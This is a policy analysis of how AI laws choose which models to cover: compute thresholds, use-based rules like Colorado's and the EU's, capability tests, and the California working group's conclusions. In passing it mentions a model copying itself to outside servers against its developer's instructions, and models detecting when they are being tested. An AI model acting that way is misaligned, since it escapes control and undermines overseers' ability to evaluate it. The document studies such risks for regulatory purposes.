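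A narrow model's ability alone does not determine how dangerous it is, however. It may be useful only to someone who already knows what to do with a molecular design, whereas a general chatbot can explain each step to a beginner. The two kinds of model could also be more dangerous together than either is alone, and a law that assessed each model separately would have difficulty addressing that combined risk.

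### How far small models lag behind the largest

By 2026, several models trained with much less than 10^26 FLOP could match some of the previous year's largest models. The table gives figures from data Epoch AI published in May 2026, with scores on its index of general capability.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
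| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 did about as well as Grok 4, which was six months older and was trained with perhaps 86 times as much compute. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order of the last four models means little. If the compute estimates are even roughly right, only Grok 4 would have crossed SB 1047's compute threshold.

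GPT-5 is evidence against assuming that the most dangerous model is always the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company had shifted its effort to post-training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, but for a while OpenAI's flagship model may have been below the threshold that California's legislators had set for frontier AI.

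The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs had probably passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that ten models would have done so by 2026. Any count is an estimate because many companies keep their compute figures private.

Most tests of how far small models lag compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. An open model could be very large, but the leading ones with known compute have been well below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Z.ai would have had to increase its training compute 23-fold for GLM-4.7's successor, GLM-5.2, to reach the threshold six months later.

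The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

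Epoch AI's index shows that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best performance from a year or less earlier. This strongly supports the claim that small models will match today's large ones, and suggests they will do so quickly.

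The evidence does not support the claim that open and closed models are equally dangerous at the same time. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that this open model scored 21 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Two closed models already available to the public, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38 and 41 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April, it recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, and it did not know whether open models would repeat them.

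The lag may also be longer than the public tests suggest, because developers can tune models to do well on tests they have seen. When CAISI ran a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and the three closed models scored between 81 and 90. On a test CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the others scored between 61 and 80. *How far behind are open models* compares larger sets of public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

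None of these results settles whether training compute predicts danger in biology. AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but it did not check whether the answers were right. Newsom's prediction could be correct for a specialized biology model even if it is wrong about hacking.

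### Cheap open models without safeguards

A weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one if people can use it without restrictions. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls, and users can then remove the remaining safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused any of ten attack-development tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose.

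Such models are also cheap to run. At the developers' listed prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. These were researchers' experiments, so they show what misuse would cost but not how often criminals misuse the models.

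Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A critic named Papadatos replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

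This is the best support for Newsom's prediction outside biology. A model several months behind the frontier might cause more harm than the most capable model if the latter has good safeguards. But the danger here comes mainly from open release. A very large open model would pose the same danger, and SB 1047 would have covered it, while a small closed model might have good safeguards. Size matters mostly because smaller models are cheaper to run and more people can run them on their own machines.

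### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Researchers were already arguing about compute thresholds before the veto. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She also showed that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

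That example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the number of parameters is only one part of training compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24. The smaller model therefore had less than a twentieth of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. It still outperformed the larger model with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, but both models were far below the thresholds she was criticizing.

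Heim and Koessler agreed with much of her evidence but disagreed with her about what thresholds are for. They thought compute should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and that the safeguards each model needs should then depend on tests of its abilities. This first filter can be crude if the models it flags by mistake face only minor consequences. They also thought that most AI rules, such as those against discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute.

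SB 1047 mostly followed this plan, but its annual audits went further than the bill's best academic defense would justify. Heim and Koessler also said that developers should be able to drop precautions that tests prove unnecessary, and the audits had no such exemption.

Dean Ball, who had supported the veto, held a similar view. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he accepted compute thresholds as a way to get the largest developers to talk to the government about their safety plans, but thought they would probably not work for rules that imposed real costs. Ball and the defenders of thresholds could therefore agree that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and still disagree about whether SB 1047's duties were light enough.

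Evidence since then has made it harder to decide where to set a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm regulators unless they raise the threshold or hire more staff. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for lowering the threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train. It adds that governments could probably no longer control AI through compute if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model.

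Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which danger the law is meant to address. To catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A threshold meant to give early warning of new dangers can rise with the largest models, because those will probably show new abilities first, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to each year's models, along with an index of several measures of risk. Such a threshold would keep up with the most advanced models, but it might exempt last year's most dangerous ones just as small developers learned to reproduce them.

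Arnold and Bernardo wanted lawmakers to combine compute with capability tests and to update both regularly. They complained that SB 1047's final draft allowed updates to its thresholds only for inflation, but that was true only of the dollar figures, since the compute thresholds could be revised annually. Newsom's experts later took a similar view, calling thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

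*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by test results instead of training compute, and includes any general-purpose system whose results are no more than a year behind the best. This definition would have covered GPT-5 whatever its training compute, along with open models that trail the leaders by a few months. But test results come too late for duties that begin before training, such as protecting the model from theft.

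## Regulating by size, by use and by harm

Lawmakers can use either compute or test results to choose which models a law covers. Newsom also complained that SB 1047 overlooked how people use AI, and any such law has to settle which harms it aims to prevent. SB 1047 chose models by size, attached no duties to particular uses, and aimed to prevent a short list of catastrophes. Lawmakers can combine these choices freely, so a law about large models could address unfair hiring and a law about small ones could address catastrophes.

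The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It had no test of model size, and its duties of care addressed only algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, age, disability and other protected traits. The law would have covered a tiny model that sorted loan applications, but it would not have addressed the use of a model to help build a weapon, whatever the model's size.

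The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) have no test of model size either, but they consider a far broader range of harms than the other rules. The risk assessments they require can cover discrimination, lost income, higher prices, physical violence, stigma and emotional distress.

Legislators could have deleted the thresholds from SB 1047 and kept its list of critical harms. The bill would then have covered many small developers but no new kinds of harm. Legislators could instead have kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and required developers above it to test their models for racial bias. Someone can therefore object to the size test without asking for the law to cover more harms.

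### Legal meanings for the veto's three phrases

Newsom wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", involves "critical decision-making" or uses "sensitive data". He did not define these phrases. Definitions of similar phrases in other laws and bills show how a statute could define them, but not what Newsom meant.

The closest match for "high-risk environments" is Annex III of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law from 2024. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the annex lists eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A system is high-risk if people use it in one of these areas for a purpose specified there. Under employment, the annex lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A chatbot that told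 staff when the canteen opened would not be high-risk just because a personnel department ran it. Another heading covers systems that assess people for public benefits, score their credit or price their life and health insurance. Model size is not a criterion in any of these entries.

The annex is law, but the duties attached to it do not apply yet. They will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Officials are also still working out which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote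 about six pages to the entry on public benefits alone.

American lawmakers usually use the term "consequential decision" for "critical decision-making". Colorado's 2024 law defined this as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law classified an AI system as high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that its output helped with the decision and could change the outcome.

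That law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original would have started, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law begins on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) dropped legal services from the list of uses and kept the other seven areas, but it changed the duties much more, and with them much of the law's purpose. The 2024 law would have required yearly impact assessments and reasonable care against discrimination. Its replacement mostly requires companies to tell people about the system, explain adverse outcomes, let people correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

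California's attempt was AB 2930, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to prevent algorithmic discrimination by automated tools that make consequential decisions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Developers and users would have had to assess the tools' impact, and people would have had the right to know about a tool, opt out and receive an explanation. By late August 2024 legislators had narrowed the bill mainly to employment, according to BABL AI's *California Lawmakers Propose AI Bill to Combat Algorithmic Bias* (2024). CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024) shows that the bill went to the inactive file on 31 August at Senator Thomas Umberg's request, so it never reached Newsom. Four weeks later he vetoed SB 1047, partly because it did not take critical decisions into account. Bauer-Kahan tried again with AB 1018, but in September 2025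 she postponed it to 2026 for more talks with Newsom and over 70 opponents, CalMatters reported.

These rules also differ in how much a machine has to contribute to a decision. Suppose a program ranks job applicants, and a recruiter who understands the ranking reads the applications and is free to choose someone else. Both of Colorado's laws would cover the program if its ranking affected the result. California's privacy regulations would not treat it as automated decision-making, because they limit that term to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A company can therefore avoid the California duties by giving a person real authority over the outcome. This may be a good result, but "critical decision-making" could cover most hiring software or little of it, depending on the test used.

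The same regulations give a long definition of "sensitive data" that includes government identity numbers, precise location, racial or ethnic origin, immigration status, religious beliefs, genetic and neural data, health information, and any personal information about consumers the business knows are under 16. A business must assess the risks before processing such information. The regulations have been in force since 1 January 2026, although businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the separate rules on automated decisions. The definition covers private information rather than dangerous information, so it includes a patient's genome but not the genome of a deadly virus, which is not information about any person.

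Similarly, consequential decisions and most of the EU uses described above concern what a system does to an identifiable person, such as an applicant, a borrower or a patient. But the victims of a biological attack may never have dealt with the system that helped cause it.

### Six cases

In the table below, the size-based rule uses SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds, and the large models are above both. The use-based rule follows the EU's list and Colorado's 2026 law. The capability-based rule is hypothetical and covers a model of any size if tests show it could materially help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack.

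| Case | Size-based rule | Use-based rule | Capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small résumé-screening model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Very large model drafting emails | Covered | Not covered | Covered if tests find a dangerous ability |
| Small specialized biology model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if tests find a dangerous ability |
| Large model advising a benefits agency | Covered, but for other harms | Covered | Covered if tests find a dangerous ability, but for other harms |
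| Distilled open model used in a cyberattack | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if someone tests it before release |
| Large model used only inside its developer | Covered | Mostly not covered | Covered if testing comes before internal use |

The résumé-screening model is the easiest case for regulating by use. In its published examples, the European Commission classifies as high-risk, with no exception available, a system that evaluates candidates and affects which of them employers see. A test for dangerous abilities would find nothing, because such a model usually causes harm by doing its job badly, for example by misreading an unusual career or penalizing an employment gap. A more capable model may well be safer for hiring decisions, even though greater capability generally increases the danger of mass-casualty harms.

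Newsom's complaint about basic functions applies to the model that drafts emails, since SB 1047 would have put its full set of duties on the developer. Colorado's new law excludes tools that a person uses solely to draft, translate or summarize material for human review. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A capability rule would depend on what else the model could do, regardless of its use for emails.

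One of Newsom's criteria, the use of sensitive data, might bring this model back under regulation. California's definition of sensitive information includes the contents of a consumer's emails, unless the business is the intended recipient. A company whose assistant read its customers' inboxes would probably have to carry out a risk assessment, even if the task were basic.

Neither size nor use is a good basis for regulating the small biology model. It is far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, although a separate, lower threshold for biological models might cover it. Colorado's law applies only to technology that processes personal data and helps to decide something about an individual, and a model that designs proteins does neither. A use-based rule would apply if a clinic used the model to choose treatments, but it would protect the clinic's patients, not the people a new pathogen might infect.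 A capability rule is better suited to this danger, but it works only if somebody tests the model, and the 10^26 threshold would not identify it as one to test.

A large model that advises a benefits agency comes under both the size rule and the use rule. SB 1047 would have made its developer guard against weapons and cyberattacks, but it would not have required anyone to check whether the model gave officials bad advice about disabled applicants. The EU's list addresses that risk. The EU's *Recital 58* explains that people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

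American rules handle this case less well. Colorado's law lists public benefits, but its duties fall on persons "doing business in Colorado", which may not include state agencies. California's privacy regulations don't cover it because government bodies are not businesses, public benefits are not on the list of significant decisions, and a decision counts as human if an official properly weighs the model's advice.

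The size rule doesn't cover the distilled model in the cyberattack, because the model took little compute to train and is not legally a derivative of the larger one. The use rule doesn't cover it either, because nobody offered it for a listed purpose. The EU's heading on critical infrastructure covers systems that help run power or water networks, not systems used to attack them. A capability rule could put duties on the developer, who is much easier to find than the attacker. But the tests would have to come before the developer published the weights, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

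Finally, a developer might use a large model only inside the company, perhaps to write code for its next model. The model would then have no customers, and no consumer's loan or job would be at stake. Colorado's law does not count a company as a developer if it builds a system for internal use and keeps it in-house, though the company would still have duties as an employer if it used the system to hire staff. SB 1047 would have covered the model from before training began, and would have barred most internal use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. If a capability rule required tests only for a public release, the developer might never have to run them.

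### What use-based rules miss

Use-based rules work best when somebody openly chooses a purpose. A bank knows that it is using software to decide on loans, and so does the company that sold it. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the 2026 bill as making developers and deployers responsible only for a tool's intended use in a consequential decision. That is fair to a software company whose customer uses the tool in a way the company never agreed to. But a rule limited to intended use does not cover misuse, and people planning a crime, such as breaking into a hospital's network, will not complete an impact assessment.

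Lawmakers could respond by adding cyberattacks to the list of high-risk uses. Imposing duties on attackers would achieve little, because cyberattacks are already a crime. If the duties fell on developers instead, developers would have to work out in advance whether their models could help an attacker, which would make this a capability rule in practice.

Loss of control is also hard to regulate by use. If a model acts against its developer's instructions, for example by copying itself to another company's servers, no user has chosen that purpose and no list of uses would include it. The danger may also arise inside the company, before anyone has deployed the model in a regulated setting.

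A law can target some misuse by naming the harm directly. In the same session as SB 1047, Newsom signed AB 1831 and SB 1381, which extended child pornography laws to material that people alter or generate with AI, according to the law firm Linklaters. These laws apply regardless of the model's size or the setting. The EU went further in 2026 and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it puts a system intended to produce such material on the market. It also breaks the ban if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it, including measures against foreseeable misuse. The EU said the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical ability.

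This approach is useful, but it would be hard to extend to mass casualties. A developer can try an image generator to see whether it will undress a person in a photograph. Nobody can safely try out a model's advice to see whether it leads to a working pathogen, so developers would need expensive tests by experts. Without some filter by size or ability, every developer would have to run these tests or guess that its model was harmless.

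### What size-based rules miss

Size-based rules leave out the ordinary decisions that small systems make about people. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because a program can reject job applicants with a simple statistical formula that takes almost no computation, and a threshold low enough to include it would include nearly all software. A list of uses works better here, although it also needs limits. Colorado's legislators had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers, databases and spam filters from their new law by name. They also excluded spreadsheets, but only those that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

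Size-based rules also regulate the company that trains the model. In hiring or benefits decisions, the employer or agency often has more control over the result, because it chooses the data, decides how much weight to give the output, and deals with the person affected. A developer could comply fully with SB 1047 without knowing that a customer was using its model to rank tenants.

### Using both, and what it would cost

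The natural approach is to regulate by size for catastrophic harms and by use for consequential decisions. Arnold and Bernardo gave a good reason for this in their comments to Newsom's experts. A policy on algorithmic discrimination, they wrote, concerns different systems, companies and tradeoffs from a policy on cybersecurity threats. A burden that a few rich developers can absorb might ruin startups trying to bring AI into health care. They also thought foundation models needed some rules of their own, because their benefits and risks "cut across clean sectoral categories". The EU AI Act already combines the two approaches. It has a list of high-risk uses, separate duties for general-purpose models, and a presumption that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks.

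In August 2024 the California Legislature was considering both SB 1047 and AB 2930. If both had become law, the state would have had size-based rules for catastrophes and use-based rules for at least some employment decisions. This would have addressed the complaint that the law overlooked critical decisions, but not the complaint that it burdened harmless uses, because the developer of the email model would have had the same duties as under SB 1047 alone.

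The combination would also have left out the small biology model and the distilled model in the cyberattack, because neither size nor use covers them. These cases best fit Newsom's warning about small models. To include them, a law also needs a capability test. If a model must both exceed the size threshold and show a dangerous ability, the law becomes narrower and still misses every small model. If meeting either condition is enough, the law covers the small models, but their developers have to test them or persuade a regulator that testing is unnecessary.

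Arnold and Bernardo preferred to use compute as a first filter, which would exempt small models from the capability tests. But they also thought that rules against specific uses or risks might need to cover distilled models. For paperwork, they thought developers could file once for a group of similar models. This division is sensible, though a regulator would still have to find out which small models came from which large ones.

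Several of the costs would fall on companies and agencies that have never trained a model. SB 1047 would have regulated a handful of rich developers, while a law on consequential decisions applies to employers, landlords, lenders, insurers and schools. Where both laws applied, as with the benefits agency, the developer would have to assess catastrophic risks and also supply documents on the system's limits when used for decisions about people. Colorado's law reduces the overlap by exempting the maker of a component if another company builds it into a decision-making system without the maker's knowledge.

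Arnold and Bernardo suggested other ways to reduce the burden, including lighter duties for small companies, different definitions for different duties, and exemptions that developers can earn. For example, the law might release a model from some requirements if months of deployment showed that it had not materially contributed to a particular risk. This would work well for harms frequent enough to measure, but much less well for mass casualties, because a model could draft emails harmlessly for a year and still give one user the help he needed for an attack.

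Use-based regulation also looks harder now than it did at the time of the veto. Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes to its substance and only postponed its start from February to June 2026. They then replaced it before that date. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by sixteen months, and Bauer-Kahan tried unsuccessfully for three years to pass a bill on consequential decisions. A state that wanted both kinds of rule would do better to pass them separately, so that a delay in defining high-risk hiring software did not hold up the rules on weapons and cyberattacks.

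## What the expert working group concluded about thresholds

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, and largely left it to them to work out how to choose which models to regulate. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (the Report) on 17 June 2025. One chapter is about how to determine which companies and models a law should cover.

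### The Working Group and its remit

Li and Chayes had opposed SB 1047. Cuéllar was a former California Supreme Court justice, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing. Outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Pamela Samuelson, who had agreed with the call for more evidence. Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so the conclusions are not their institutions' positions.

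The working group's three leaders promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They released the draft on 18 March and took public comments until 8 April. Universities, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 comments. By June, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom's office offered the final version as a framework for policymakers across the country in its press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

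Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, yet he asked his experts to concentrate on frontier models. His office repeated the request in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), when the draft came out. The Working Group kept to frontier models and left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centers and "the full range of specific ways in which AI capabilities can be misused". It neither endorsed nor opposed any bill.

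The Report, however, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, not necessarily the largest. Its examples from March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has only 32 billion parameters. By the usual formula, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 520 trillion tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. So at least one model that the governor's experts considered frontier was almost certainly far too small for the bill to cover.

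### What had changed since the veto

The Working Group thought AI had advanced quickly in less than nine months. It cited reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's Operator could book tables and order groceries, though the evidence that agents were useful was still uneven.

The evidence of danger had also grown, some of it after the March draft. The Report cites these examples from 2025:

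- In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.
- In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks.
- On a test of virology questions, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists.

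The Working Group added that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests might understate the harm the models could do after release. It described such effects as benign for now.

This is the closest the Working Group came to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. It shows the direction of change but gives no date or level of compute at which models would become dangerous. For forecasts, the group relied on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose contributors disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and found some evidence for each view. The governor's own experts therefore also produced no forecast precise enough to justify the bill's 10^26 figure.

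Much of the new evidence also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which decided what to test and how much to publish. This strengthens the argument that the state needed disclosure rules to get the evidence Newsom wanted. It is less relevant to his warning about small models, because these three companies were among the richest developers in the world.

### Marginal risk

The Working Group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk a foundation model adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot explains how to make a toxin, but anyone can find the same instructions with a quick web search, the marginal risk is small. If the chatbot can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong, the marginal risk may be much larger. SB 1047 contained a limited version of this idea, since it excluded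 harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. A regulator who compared each new model with the previous year's models might approve ten small increases in risk that add up to a large one. The Working Group avoids this by comparing models with earlier technologies, but a model could then count as a serious added risk even when several free models already offer the same help and restricting one more would achieve little.

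Marginal risk is also hardest to estimate for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Following the international report, the Working Group divided the risks of foundation models by the strength of the evidence. There was already clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The evidence was growing but still unclear for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking, loss of control and large effects on the labor market. The Working Group treated these gaps as a reason for rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting, rather than a reason for the state to wait.

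But marginal risk alone cannot determine which companies a law covers, because the law needs a quantity that a company can look up and compare with a threshold.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Working Group started from the principle that a company's obligations should be proportionate to the risk it creates. Thresholds are a standard way to do this. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer supervision than smaller ones. The Working Group accepted that any threshold is imperfect, because most risks rise gradually and lawmakers have to use what they can measure.

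The Report distinguishes four kinds of threshold and gives a precedent for each from another field:

- A developer-level threshold depends on the company, such as its number of employees. Federal workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs.
- A cost-level threshold depends on the resources that go into a model, such as training compute. The precedent is a clean-air program that requires permits for plants that could emit more than a certain tonnage of pollution.
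- A model-level threshold depends on the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Federal law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which laboratories test.
- An impact-level threshold depends on what happens after release, such as how many businesses use the model. The European Union puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

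The Working Group listed SB 1047 as an example of a threshold based on the monetary cost of training. This description is incomplete, because the bill required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. Both are cost-level measures, so the bill still belongs in the cost-level category.

Impact can include the type of use as well as the number of users. The Working Group mentioned AI systems that affect people's chances in employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice. Considering the type of use addresses Newsom's concern about critical decisions, which was not part of SB 1047's coverage test.

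The Working Group recommended that, by default, a law's threshold should match its aim. Legislators who want to protect startups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent the misuse of a dangerous ability, they should base the threshold on tests of that ability, and to address disruption across society, they should base it on impact.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent mass casualties and major cyberattacks, so under this rule its natural threshold would have been a test result. But some of the bill's duties began before training, when no result would have been available. The Working Group allowed for such difficulties. It noted that lawmakers had already used training compute as a proxy for capability, misuse and wider harm, and it suggested practical ways to decide when a proxy will work.

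### Three practical tests

Determination time is the point at which someone can first know the quantity. Measurability depends on how hard the quantity is to measure and whether experts agree on a method. External verifiability means that people outside the company can check the result. The table shows how three possible thresholds compare on these criteria.

| Test | Training compute | Capability test | Number of users |
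|---|---|---|---|
| Determination time | Developers can estimate it before training | After the model exists | After deployment |
| Measurability | Fairly well-established methods, with some hard cases | Experts still disagree about methods | Easy for a company's own service, hard for downloaded models |
| External verifiability | Possible for those who run or monitor the data centers | Possible for outsiders with access to the model | Requires records from developers and distributors |

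The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can know in advance whether a law will apply and prepare for it. As the Working Group pointed out, a state cannot reasonably expect a company to follow rules about training data if the company learns only after deployment that they applied.

A capability test is closer to the danger itself, and outsiders can repeat it, but they may get a different result. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, gave the example of OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI's score for the model on a mathematics test was substantially different from OpenAI's own. If a legal threshold had fallen between the two scores, whether the law covered the model would have depended on which score was used.

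CDT also noted that developers now release frequent small updates, which can add up to a large change without any major launch. CDT raised this as a problem for disclosure rules, but it applies equally to thresholds. A model might pass a test in January and fail it in June, so a law based on capability has to specify when developers must test again.

The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with adoption, such as a fault in a model that thousands of businesses depend on, but not for a biological attack, which takes only one user. A threshold based on users would also miss a powerful model that its developer uses only in-house. The developer of an open model may not know how many people are running it, so the Working Group thought the state might need another way to monitor the market.

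The Working Group used New York's experience to show why outside checks matter. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may do nothing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a silent company is exempt or breaking the law.

None of these measures does well on every criterion. A law could use compute before training, capability tests before release and user numbers after deployment, as each becomes available. The Working Group did not set out this sequence, but it agreed with an article by Nelson and colleagues that a single metric is inadequate. It pointed to the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk but also lets the regulator consider a model's test results, training data or reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a dangerous model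 that falls below the numerical thresholds.

### The conclusions on scope

The Working Group first concluded that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and possibly risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a huge retailer or bank only experimenting with AI would look large. The Working Group was warning against "customary" measures that take no account of the AI industry, so it did not rule out every threshold based on the developer.

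The Report states, "Cost-level thresholds such as training compute should not be used alone." The Working Group recognized that developers can measure compute and estimate it early, but thought that more efficient training, distillation and longer reasoning at run time were making compute a worse guide to risk. It added that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, "may function best when used as an initial filter" to identify, with little effort, developers who may need more scrutiny. Heim and Koessler had proposed essentially the same approach in 2024.

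The Working Group also wrote that training compute "may still be the most attractive option" among cost-level measures, because money and dataset size are harder to compare between developers. This ranked compute above other measures of cost, not above tests of what a model can do. Covington's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) left out that qualification and said that compute thresholds might be the most attractive option for policymakers.

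The Working Group called thresholds based on risk evaluations and downstream impact "promising for safety and corporate governance policy", but added that "they have practical issues". The main problem with evaluations is deciding which ones to trust. The group hoped that testing by the American and British government institutes, along with companies' own safety frameworks, would lead to agreement. Developers also often lack the information needed to assess downstream impact.

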